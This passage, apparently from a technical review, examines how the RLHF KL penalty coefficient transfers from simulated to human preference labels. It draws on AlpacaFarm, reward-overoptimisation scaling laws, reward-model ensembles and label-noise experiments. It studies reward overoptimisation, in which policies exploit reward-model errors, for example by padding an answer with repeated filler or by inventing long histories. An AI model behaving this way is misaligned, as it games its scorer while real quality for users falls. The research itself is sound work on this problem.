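If reward scale were the whole explanation, the score gaps learned from human labels would be about ten times as large as those learned from simulated labels. The paper doesn't report typical score gaps, but label consistency gives a rough estimate, because a reward model that fits its labels well has score gaps equal to the log-odds of those labels.

To measure consistency, Dubois and colleagues compared one annotation with the majority of three others from the same source. The two disagreed 35% of the time for humans and 43% of the time for the simulated training labels. Taken at face value, a human label matches the usual choice 65% of the time (log-odds of 0.62) and a simulated label 57% of the time (log-odds of 0.28). The reward scale would then be about twice as large for human labels as for simulated ones. If a KL penalty of 0.02 is right for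 human labels, adjusting for reward scale alone would give about 0.009 for simulated labels, more than four times the value the team chose.

This is a rough estimate, and the most obvious correction makes the difference in scale smaller. A majority of only three noisy labels is often wrong, so disagreement with it overstates how inconsistent a single label is. Suppose every label matches the usual choice with the same probability p. The majority of three then matches it with probability m = 3p² − 2p³, and a fourth label disagrees with that majority with probability p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m. Solving for p gives the corrected figures in the table:

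| Source of labels | Disagreement with majority of three | Log-odds at face value | Corrected p | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 35% | 0.62 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 13 simulated annotators with flips | 43% | 0.28 | 66% | 0.64 |
| 13 simulated annotators without flips | 26% | 1.05 | 80% | 1.40 |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 2.20 | 92% | 2.40 |

The two rows for the simulated pool provide a check on the correction. Flipping a quarter of labels that are 80% consistent should leave them 65% consistent, and the measured disagreement implies 66%. After the correction, the human scale is only about 1.6 times the simulated one.

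The reward model scores also suggest a modest difference. Dubois and colleagues plotted win rate against the average reward model score as they optimised harder. The average scores run from roughly 0.5 to 1.5 for human labels, from −0.25 to 0.5 for the noisy simulated labels, and from 1.5 to 3.5 for labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. These ranges are about 1, 0.75 and 2 wide. More consistent labels should give wider ranges, and the GPT-4 range is indeed the widest and the noisy simulator's the narrowest, but the human range is only about a third wider than the noisy simulator's. The widths are a crude measure of scale because they also depend on how far each run optimised against its reward model.

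The difference between human and simulated labels could be larger for clear-cut preferences than on average. The flips cap the log-odds of simulated labels at 1.10, whereas people may be nearly unanimous about obvious cases and guess at the rest. For example, if humans were 95% consistent on a third of the pairs and chose at random on the others, they would still disagree with a majority of three about 35% of the time. On the clear third, their log-odds would be 2.94, compared with 0.97 after the flips for simulated annotators with the same underlying preference. The human scale would then be three times the simulated one on those pairs, which still leaves a factor of more than three unexplained.

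Differences in accuracy probably don't explain the gap, because the lower accuracy that comes with noise should have brought the two coefficients closer together. The PPO code doesn't explain much of it either. PPO updates a model according to each response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected after subtracting the penalty. The code normalised the advantages across each batch, so multiplying all rewards and β by the same number changes the updates very little, and the simple rule that only their ratio matters should hold fairly well.

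Early stopping may explain more of the difference between the two coefficients. The paper reports no KL distances, but suppose a run stops at 10 nats. The penalty then subtracts 0.02 from the objective at β = 0.002 and 0.2 at β = 0.02. A penalty of 0.02 is negligible compared with a rise of 0.75 in the average score, so the simulated run would have relied almost entirely on early stopping. In that case, many other small values of β would have worked about as well as 0.002, and the ratio between the two coefficients has little meaning. A sweep showing win rates at several values of β would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

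### Label noise and overoptimisation

Dubois and colleagues added noise to their simulator so that it would reproduce overoptimisation. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as training pushed the reward model's score higher. The noisy simulator produced the same pattern. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, even though this annotator agreed with humans about as often as the simulator's full pool of annotators did.

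A simulator in which scores never fall with further optimisation is nearly useless for tuning β, because the weakest penalty and the longest run always look best. AlpacaFarm reports a similar error when comparing methods. By the GPT-4 annotator's ratings, picking the best of 1,024 responses was much better than PPO, but human judges preferred the PPO model.

To find the cause of the downturn, the team used best-of-n sampling, in which the reference policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Raising n from 1 to 1,024 optimises harder against the reward model without training the policy further. The team trained reward models on labels from the 13 annotators with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels flipped, and had simulated judges score the selected responses. The downturn appeared only at 25% and above, and was generally worse with more flips. A second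 test separated the effect of the flips from that of using varied annotators. Adding 25% flips to the labels from the single GPT-4 prompt produced a downturn, while using the 13 annotators without flips did not. Random noise was therefore the main cause, although the downturn was strongest when flips and multiple annotators were combined.

The team chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tested that produced overoptimisation. The match with human data is partly a result of that choice, so it isn't independent evidence that the simulator behaves like people. The added noise also made the simulated labels less consistent than the human ones. On the corrected figures in the table, flipping about 12% of labels would lower the pool's consistency from 80% to the human level of 73%. But the tests with 17.5% flips showed no downturn, so a simulator with 12% flips probably wouldn't have shown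 one either.

This suggests that random inconsistency isn't the only cause of overoptimisation with human labels. People may share biases that a reward model exaggerates, or their mistakes may cluster on certain kinds of responses, as in the theoretical example where errors on mediocre answers are enough to undo all the gains. The 13 annotators may not have made those errors, or the simulated judges may have made them too and so missed the damage. Whatever the reason, the team needed more random noise than people produce to get a realistic downturn, and the extra noise shrinks the reward scale. A simulator built this way can reproduce the rise and fall in quality but still give a β that is too small for human labels.

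The calculation behind the 12% figure assumes that annotators are equally consistent on every pair, and the flip tests all used best-of-n sampling with simulated judges. PPO might be more sensitive to noise, because it can shift the policy toward responses that the reference policy would almost never generate. Repeating the flip tests with PPO and recording the best β at each flip rate would show how much of the tenfold difference comes from the added noise.

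### Why the rankings still matched

The team trained and judged each method once in each pipeline, then compared the two rankings of methods using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 without the models the team hadn't trained.

Besides PPO, DPO and best-of-n, they tested several simpler methods. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on the responses that best-of-n selects. Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the winning response in each labelled pair. Binary reward conditioning tags responses as good or bad during training and then asks the model for good ones. Quark groups responses by reward and trains on the best group, with a KL penalty. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, with standard errors mostly between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points, and the coefficient for each method that has one:

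| Model or method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | β, simulated labels | β, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (not trained by the team) | 79.0% | 69.8% | – | – |
| ChatGPT (not trained by the team) | 61.4% | 52.9% | – | – |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested | 0.1 | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | – | – |
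| Supervised model, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% | – | – |
| Supervised model, 10,000 examples (reference policy) | 36.7% | 44.3% | – | – |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | – | – |
| Quark | 35.6% | not tested | 0.05 | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | not tested | – | – |
| Davinci001 (not trained by the team) | 24.4% | 32.5% | – | – |
| LLaMA 7B (not trained by the team) | 11.3% | 6.5% | – | – |

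The rankings differ in two places. Human judges preferred the supervised model trained on 10,000 examples, while simulated judges preferred the one trained on 52,000. Human judges also put PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while simulated judges put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues don't consider either difference a serious mistake. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both kinds of judges favored longer answers. In a later evaluation with slightly different simulated judges and no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model 44%. The simulated judges' bias toward text from their own underlying models may also have helped ChatGPT, since four of the 13 judges ran on it.

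The correlation of 0.98 includes easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against an untuned LLaMA model, that any reasonable judge would get right. These pairs raise the correlation without testing how well findings about preference training carry over. The figure of 0.94 is based on six models, two of which are supervised models that never used preference labels. Only PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME learned from preference labels in both pipelines. These four methods ranked in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

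PPO is also the only one of those four with a KL coefficient, β, and the team tuned β separately in each pipeline, so the matching rankings are not evidence that β transfers. The team tuned the coefficients for DPO and Quark only on simulated labels, and no human judges scored the results.

Tuning β on human labels may even have been necessary for the rankings to match. With human labels, PPO beat best-of-1024 by 4.4 points. If using the β tuned in simulation had lowered that PPO score by five points, best-of-1024 would have come first, and the simulator would have ranked the wrong method first. In simulation, the two were only 1.8 points apart, which is within the margin of error. AlpacaFarm's results support using the simulator to choose among methods, provided the developer tunes the winner again on human labels.

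### Human judgement of models trained in simulation

The researchers also asked crowdworkers to judge PPO models trained on simulated labels. The model trained on the noisy simulator's labels won 43% of comparisons with Davinci003, slightly fewer than the reference policy's 44%. The model trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, compared with 55% for PPO trained on human labels and 51% for best-of-16 with a reward model trained on human labels. In their blog post, Dubois and colleagues call this direct use of simulator-trained models "brittle".

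Simulator design therefore involves a trade-off. The noise that gives AlpacaFarm realistic overoptimisation also makes its labels worse to learn from, while the more consistent GPT-4 labels produce a better model but don't show the danger of training for too long. Dubois and colleagues recommend the noisy version for developing methods and the GPT-4 version for training models that will go straight to users. They don't recommend a version for finding β. The noisy simulator gives a reward scale that is too small, and the GPT-4 simulator shows no downturn when the penalty becomes too weak.

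The 43% result also suggests that part of the tenfold difference in β could come from who judged the models during tuning, in addition to any difference in reward scale. Simulated judges rated the PPO model about 10 points above the reference policy, but human judges saw no improvement. Tuning β against human judgments, with the same simulated training labels, might well have led to a stronger penalty or an earlier stop.

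Answer lengths are consistent with the simulated run having drifted further. The reference policy's answers averaged 278 characters. After 80 steps of PPO, the average was 624 characters with human labels and 863 with simulated ones. With human labels, the average was 683 at step 40 and fell to 496 by step 200. Longer answers weren't always more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the reference policy answered "the German people". The model trained on simulated labels gave a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and named it Berlinium. The model trained on human labels gave a better answer, though it described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor.

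Length is only an indirect sign of drift, and it can't show whether the labels or the coefficients were responsible, because the two runs differed in both. Separating the two effects would take a PPO run on each set of labels with the other set's coefficient, and human judges for both runs. The labels already existed, each run needed less than two hours of computing, and the human judging would have cost \$484 at the team's prices. The run on human labels with β = 0.002 would have been more useful, because it would have measured what a developer loses by using the simulator's coefficient.

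## Controlled experiments inside simulators

AlpacaFarm's two PPO runs differed in their labels, judges and coefficients, so nobody can tell which difference changed the best β. When a program supplies both the labels and the verdicts, researchers can change one feature of the feedback and hold the rest fixed. These experiments show fairly clearly that a better reward model allows a greater KL distance. The evidence about β is much less clear, and it gives only inconsistent support to the common advice to raise β when labels are noisy.

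### The curve of gold score against KL distance

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty at all, so that the policy drifted further and further from the reference policy while the gold reward model scored it along the way. They found that a simple formula fits the resulting curve. Write d for the square root of the KL distance, and R for the rise in gold score since the start of training. Then

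$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(u - v \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(u - v\,d)$$

where u and v are constants that the team fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, u measures how much the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and v measures how strongly overoptimisation drags the score back down.

The team tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, without deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (a KL distance of about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

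Setting the slope to zero gives the KL distance at which each curve peaks:

$$K_{\text{PPO}} = e^{2(u/v - 1)}, \qquad K_{\text{best-of-}n} = \left(\frac{u}{2v}\right)^2$$

The formulas also show how much a developer loses by missing the peak. If we measure distance as a multiple of the best distance, and gain as a share of the peak gain, both constants cancel, so the same figures apply to every reward model that the formulas fit:

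| KL distance, as a multiple of the best | Share of peak gain kept, PPO | Share of peak gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 68% | 53% |
| 1/4 | 85% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 10 | −48% | −368% |

With PPO, missing the best KL distance by a factor of two loses at most 8% of the gain. For larger errors, going too far is much worse than stopping short. A policy that stops at a tenth of the best distance keeps two-thirds of the gain, while one that goes ten times too far ends up worse than the reference policy.

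We can convert the table's distances to β using the Gaussian model from the theory section, in which KL distance is proportional to 1/β². A β twice the best value would then keep 85% of the gain, half the best value would keep 61%, and anything below about 37% of it would leave the policy worse than it started. Using AlpacaFarm's simulated β on human labels would mean a tenfold cut, which would leave the policy far worse than it started unless the run stopped early, as AlpacaFarm's runs did. But these estimates combine a curve from one setting with a conversion from another, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

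### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues then varied the size of the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, but kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 labels. For PPO, they could use the same u for every size, while v fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The best KL distance is very sensitive to v because v appears inside an exponential. For example, with invented values of u = 2 and v = 1, the score peaks at 7.4 nats. Lowering v to 0.8 moves the peak to 20 nats but raises the peak score by only 32%. So reward models trained on simulated and human feedback may have very different best KL distances even if their peak scores are similar.

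More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 labels four times made no difference, while training once on 8,000 helped substantially. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, having started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. If this holds for more than two sizes, a developer could look for the best distance with a small policy and aim for it with a large one.

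The best distance also depends on whether labelling happens once or in rounds. Suppose a developer splits a run into k equal parts and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that the score becomes

$$R = d\,(u - v\ln d + v\ln k)$$

which peaks at a d that is k times larger, and so at a KL distance k² times larger. Two rounds instead of one would quadruple the best distance. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that u and v stay the same in every round. Still, it gives a reason for caution when someone tunes on a single batch of simulated labels and then collects human labels in several rounds.

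None of these KL distances carries over between best-of-n and PPO. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, whereas PPO builds each change on the last, so it ends up at a much larger KL distance for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. A simulator tuned to show a realistic downturn under best-of-n, such as AlpacaFarm, may therefore show it too early or too late under PPO.

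### A penalty that acts like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL distance a run had reached. At any given distance, runs with a penalty had higher reward model scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no higher. A developer who compared coefficients by reward model score at a fixed KL distance would therefore see a false advantage for the penalty.

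If a KL penalty does no more than early stopping, a developer could train once on human labels instead of sweeping over β, save the model at intervals, and pay people to judge the saved versions. This would reduce training time but not the cost of human judgement.

A penalty would still be useful because it makes it less critical exactly when training stops. If the penalty is strong enough, the KL distance levels off. Without one, training for twice the ideal time roughly quadruples the distance and, according to the table, loses 39% of the gain.

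Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and say they had seen signs that this result in particular is sensitive to them. PPO's clipping also slows the drift from the reference policy, and they don't know why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. Even if the result is robust, their coefficients would not mean much for human labels, because the gold model's perfectly consistent labels made the reward models' scores too confident. The team corrected the scale of those scores only after the runs had finished.

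### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the KL penalty with another safeguard. They used AlpacaFarm's instructions, but their labels came from a gold reward model rather than AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators. This was the 7-billion-parameter model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and in half of the experiments they then flipped 25% of the labels. The policy was Pythia 1.4B, an open language model, and most of the reward models had only 44 million parameters.

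The safeguard trains five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combines their scores. Mean optimisation takes the average. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, so a response does well only if all five models rate it highly. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which penalises responses that the models disagree about.

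With a single reward model and 25% of preference labels flipped, eliminating overoptimisation over 3,000 PPO steps required a β of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. With an ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scores, a β of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower the gold score. The ensembles still needed some penalty, because without one the gold score fell somewhat in the later part of training.

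Coste and colleagues also picked the β that gave each method its highest final gold score. Without label noise, it was 0.01 for all four methods. With 25% of labels flipped, it rose to 0.1 for mean optimisation and stayed at 0.01 for the rest, including the single reward model. For a single reward model trained on noisy labels, the β that prevented the downturn was twenty times the β that gave the best final result. A developer who keeps raising β until the downturn disappears can therefore finish with a worse model than one who tolerates some overoptimisation.

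For the single reward model, these results fit the earlier argument that noise lowers the best β by shrinking the reward scale and raises it by adding errors. The two effects may have cancelled out. But the team reports only β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and such a coarse grid could also hide a twofold or threefold shift. The rise for mean optimisation is harder to explain, since averaging ought to remove some of the errors. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5 times during training under mean optimisation, compared with 20% under uncertainty weighting, so PPO was probably finding responses that one or two of the models badly overrated, which raises an average but not a minimum.

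In one example of overoptimisation, the policy trained on a single reward model was asked for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination until it reached the length limit.

Conservative ensembles might make β easier to transfer by making its exact value matter less. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores did at least as well as a single reward model at every penalty tested, and their advantage was by far the largest when the penalty was small. With β at 0.01 and 25% of preference labels flipped, their gold scores held up even in runs extended to 10,000 steps. If performance varies that little with β, a coefficient chosen in simulation can be several times too small without doing much damage. The study did not test this with human judges.

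Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. If so, a developer could compare the held-out losses of reward models trained on simulated and human feedback and adjust the KL penalty accordingly. Results from Coste and colleagues weaken the case for this shortcut. Their five reward models trained on clean labels had similar held-out losses but behaved quite differently under best-of-n. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

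### Weakening β compared with correcting the reward model

A KL penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy moves. They pause PPO after every 100,000 sampled responses and retrain the reward model on the original labels alone, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. They then resume training with the current policy as the reference policy for the KL penalty.

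Their gold reward model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that led its size class on a standard test of reward models. It labelled about 278,000 pairs, always favouring the response it scored higher. The main task was summarising Reddit posts, and a second used AlpacaFarm instructions without the longest examples, also labelled by the gold model. On the summaries, a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three stages. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, the same policy improved only from 21.3% to 24.5%.

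Moving the reference policy weakens the penalty, because the penalty no longer includes the distance the policy has already moved. Ackermann and colleagues therefore checked whether ordinary PPO with a smaller β would do just as well. Lowering β from their default of 0.05 to 0.03 raised the gold score, but no value they tried matched the full method, either in the best gold score or in the gold score at a given KL distance. They ran this test after the main experiments and kept 0.05 for the PPO baseline, so a small part of the method's reported lead comes from the baseline's overly strong penalty.

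They also tested the parts of the method separately, with one run for each version:

| Version | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, resetting the optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO, moving the reference policy | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference policy produced about two-thirds of the improvement without any change to the reward model. The correction may have contributed little. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues capped them at ten and then raised them to the power of 0.001. As a result, even a pair that the current policy is a million times more likely to write counts for only about 0.2% more. The full method's remaining advantage is one to four percentage points, and PPO's win rate in the main experiment had a standard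 deviation of 2.7 points across random seeds.

These results complicate the idea that a penalty is merely a form of early stopping, in which changing β moves a run along a fixed curve. The full method reached a higher curve, but it changed both the reference policy and the reward model, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the penalty. The experiment does suggest that the choice of reference policy can matter more than fine adjustments to β. If so, a coefficient tuned in simulation with a fixed reference policy would be a poor guide for a human-feedback run that updates the reference policy.

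The best β may also depend on the base model. Ackermann and colleagues raised β to 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, although they used the same gold model and labelling procedure. They lacked the computing power to tune every model properly, so the change suggests this dependence but does not establish it.

In a further check, the researchers replaced the gold reward model with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI language model, which both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The supervised model won 30.1% of comparisons, ordinary PPO 57.0%, the two-stage method 62.9% and the three-stage method 70.4%. The ranking was the same as before, and the three-stage method's lead over PPO was slightly larger. This supports transferring a ranking of methods from one simulator to another. But the researchers did not vary β in this check, so it is unknown whether a different value would have worked better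 with GPT-4.1 Nano's labels.

### Does noise call for a larger β?

Developers often raise β when they suspect that their labels are noisy, on the reasoning that a policy should not stray far on the strength of unreliable evidence. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested this at Google using DPO. (Yang Gao, the lead author, is not the Leo Gao of the gold reward model experiments.) For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model on human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses from T5-Large, a policy with 770 million parameters, and the team then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

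- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), so close pairs get more wrong labels. A larger γ means more guessing.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's gold score before comparing them, like a judge who misreads quality.

The team varied the rate of each type of noise from 5% to 50% and repeated the runs 5 to 10 times. Up to a noise rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the supervised model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% noise, but made it worse at 50%, where labels are random. The type of noise made no significant difference at a given rate.

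Raising the KL penalty β did not offset the harm from noise, and on the summarisation task it lowered the win rate under random and stochastic noise. Dropout, which makes training more robust by randomly switching off parts of the network, did even worse, and higher rates of it reduced performance significantly. Discarding pairs to which the gold model gave similar scores did help. Keeping only pairs with a confidence above 80% removed more than half of the data, yet consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help with random noise, which affects clear and close pairs alike. In practice nobody has a gold model to filter with, so real filtering would presumably work less well.

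Theory can explain why a larger β fails under stochastic noise, which Im and Li call uncertain labels. This noise only shrinks the reward scale, so a developer who raises β in response moves it in the wrong direction.

The team's default β was 0.5, five times the 0.1 that Dubois and colleagues used for DPO with simulated labels. Ackermann and colleagues also chose 0.1, after comparing 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 on gold labels for summaries. If 0.5 was already too strong a penalty, raising it further would do harm with clean labels as well as noisy ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence against raising a high β than against raising a low one.

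Gao, Alon and Metzler's noise settings also provide a rare measurement of reward scale. To reach a noise rate of 25%, they needed γ = 1.25 for summaries and 0.75 for assistant answers. At every rate up to 45%, the γ for summaries was 1.6 to 1.8 times the γ for answers, which means that the gold model scores for summaries were more widely spread by the same factor. Both gold models had the same architecture and learned from human labels. If the same difference appeared in the reward models used for PPO, the best β would differ between tasks by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for that reason alone, even without a switch from human to simulated feedback.

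### Close pairs and clear pairs

Datasets also differ in how easy their pairs are to tell apart. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared three datasets in *β-DPO*, all built from Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 human-labelled dialogues. The "low gap" set keeps the original pairs, in which both responses are usually reasonable. The "high gap" set replaces each losing response with a usually much worse one written by a supervised Pythia 2.8B model. The "mixed gap" set is half low gap and half high gap. They trained Pythia models of 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on each set for one pass, and GPT-4 judged the models' answers against the responses annotators had preferred.

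Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap pairs, but a higher β improved the win rate on high-gap pairs. The pattern was less regular on the mixed set.

Wu and colleagues explain this by arguing that close pairs are informative, so the model should learn from them aggressively, while obvious pairs invite overfitting. The log-odds rule for DPO gives another explanation. If people would choose the winner of a close pair 65% of the time, its log-odds are 0.62. For a clear pair with 95% agreement, they are 2.94. DPO's target gap in log-ratios is the log-odds divided by β, so the clear pair needs a β nearly five times as large to keep the same gap. Both explanations predict the observed larger β for clearer pairs.

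The comparison is flawed, however, because no one labelled the high-gap pairs. Wu and colleagues assumed that the original winner would beat the Pythia response. Since the two texts come from different sources, a model can learn to tell them apart by style as well as by quality. The larger β may have kept the model from learning the difference in style.

Their solution is to change β during training, using the reward gap that DPO itself implies for each pair. For each batch,

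$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\left[1 + w\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\right]$$

where β₀ is the usual starting value of 0.1, M̄ is the average implied gap in the batch, M₀ is its running average over earlier batches, and w sets how strongly β responds. With w = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 0.5 above normal would have a β of 0.13. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% at all three model sizes. Setting β separately for each pair made training unstable.

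The rule would handle mislabelled pairs badly. When a label is wrong, the model often gives a higher implied reward to the response labelled as worse. The gap is then negative and the formula lowers β, so training follows the pair more closely. The team therefore filters out pairs with unusually large or small gaps before calculating β.

The usual advice has a problem, because labels can be noisy either because the pairs are close or because annotators made mistakes on clear ones. The low-gap result suggests that close pairs need a small β. Mistakes may need a larger one, as mean optimisation seemed to when Coste and colleagues flipped labels. A developer therefore can't tell from the disagreement rate whether to raise or lower β. The same applies when switching from a simulator to people. If the simulated pairs compare a strong model's answers with a weak model's, while people compare two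 similar answers from the same model, the β from simulation will probably be too large for the human data.

### Noise with a pattern

Random label flips are easy to simulate, but human errors probably follow patterns. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with length-dependent flips, which teach the model that shorter answers are better. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues and measured how often each model ranked the preferred response higher on test pairs. Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, was less accurate than plain DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%. A method that works against random flips can therefore do worse than no correction when the errors are consistently biased.

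Cho and colleagues propose GAPO, which leaves β unchanged and reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking would change sharply after a small change to the model's parameters. GAPO degraded smoothly under both kinds of noise and was the most accurate method under length-dependent flips. In a larger test, they trained Mistral 7B with 20% random flips and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. GAPO scored 27.8%, Dr. DPO 27.4% and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, 25.1%. With clean labels, averaged over three seeds, GAPO scored 34.5% and SimPO 31.4%. GAPO scored higher than SimPO with and without flips, but it was no more resistant to noise in this test, since the flips lowered both methods' scores by six to seven points.

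Cho and colleagues did not vary β, so their results can't show how patterned noise changes the best coefficient. The results do suggest that AlpacaFarm's random label flips are a poor stand-in for human error. A KL penalty can limit how far a policy follows a consistent bias, but a bias towards short answers might do harm within a few nats of the reference policy, and a developer who simulated only random flips would have no warning of it.

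### When the judge is a model

All of these experiments use a model to judge which policy is best, even when people supplied the training labels. Wu and colleagues, for instance, trained on human preferences for the low-gap pairs but used GPT-4 to measure the nine-point drop in win rate. If GPT-4 favors something that a small β encourages, such as longer answers, a different β might do best with human judges.

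Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out one source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs, and optimising for their choices can then make the policy better at producing such answers. This failure can't occur in simulation, because the gold reward model's scores define what counts as a good answer. Guarding against it might take a stronger KL penalty than the one that works best in simulation.

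They also warn that reward models may make similar mistakes. When the gold model and the smaller reward model overrate the same responses, the gold score keeps rising as the policy produces more of them, even though a person would see quality fall. The peak then appears too late, and the best β looks smaller than it is. The risk is probably greatest when the two models share training data or an architecture, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where both were versions of GPT-3.

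A more specific problem is that Coste and colleagues used their gold model far outside its training data. It was trained on about 10,000 human labels on responses by a supervised LLaMA 7B model, but they used it to score a different model's responses after thousands of PPO steps, at KL distances that reached 150 nats or more. When Dubois and colleagues optimised a policy against a reward model trained on the same human labels, the policy's win rate as judged by people peaked within 80 steps and then fell. The gold model can still show how two reward models diverge under optimisation, but its scores are not a reliable guide to human preferences at large KL distances, which are the distances that determine how small β can safely be.

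## Comparisons of simulated and human preference labels

Experiments inside simulators can't show how closely simulated labels resemble human ones. Several teams have had people and language models judge the same responses. The differences they measured should change the best β in one of three ways: by altering the reward scale, by adding errors to the reward model, or by changing the KL distance at which training starts to exploit those errors. But hardly any of these teams varied β. The main exception is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of training methods from the Allen Institute for AI. The effects on β in all other cases are predictions.

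### Consistency

Language models tend to repeat their own choices more often than people agree with one another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model judge was 86% consistent across repeated trials with some randomness in its answers, compared with 81% agreement between people in an earlier study. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 73–77% agreement between people on summaries of Reddit posts.

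These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one describes a single judge answering repeatedly and the others describe different people. As a rough guide, suppose each figure is the chance that two labels for the same pair match, and that labels from the same source are equally reliable. At 75% agreement, a human label matches the usual choice 85% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.76. At 86%, the model's label matches its usual choice 92% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.50. The simulated reward scale would then be about 1.4 times the human one, and a β tuned in simulation would be too large for human labels by the same factor. AlpacaFarm's two β values differed in the opposite direction, but its simulated labels included random flips. The direction of the correction therefore depends on how the simulator works.

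How a developer records the model's choice also affects the scale of the reward scores. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on soft labels, which were the probabilities that the model gave to answering "1" and "2". A soft label of 60% to 40% corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Rounding it to a plain win, as with a human vote, would widen the gap. The simulator's rate of agreement with people would not change, but its best β should rise.

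Repeat agreement also measures consistency only when the form of the question is fixed. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' stated preferences shift with the form of the question, and notes that people's do too. Figures for human agreement are often unavailable for comparison. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major papers on human feedback did not report agreement between annotators.

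Adding more simulated judges helps less than adding independent ones, because simulated judges' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored these shared errors. A developer who uses a panel of simulated judges to compare neighbouring values of β could therefore find a false peak.

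### Hard pairs and contested questions

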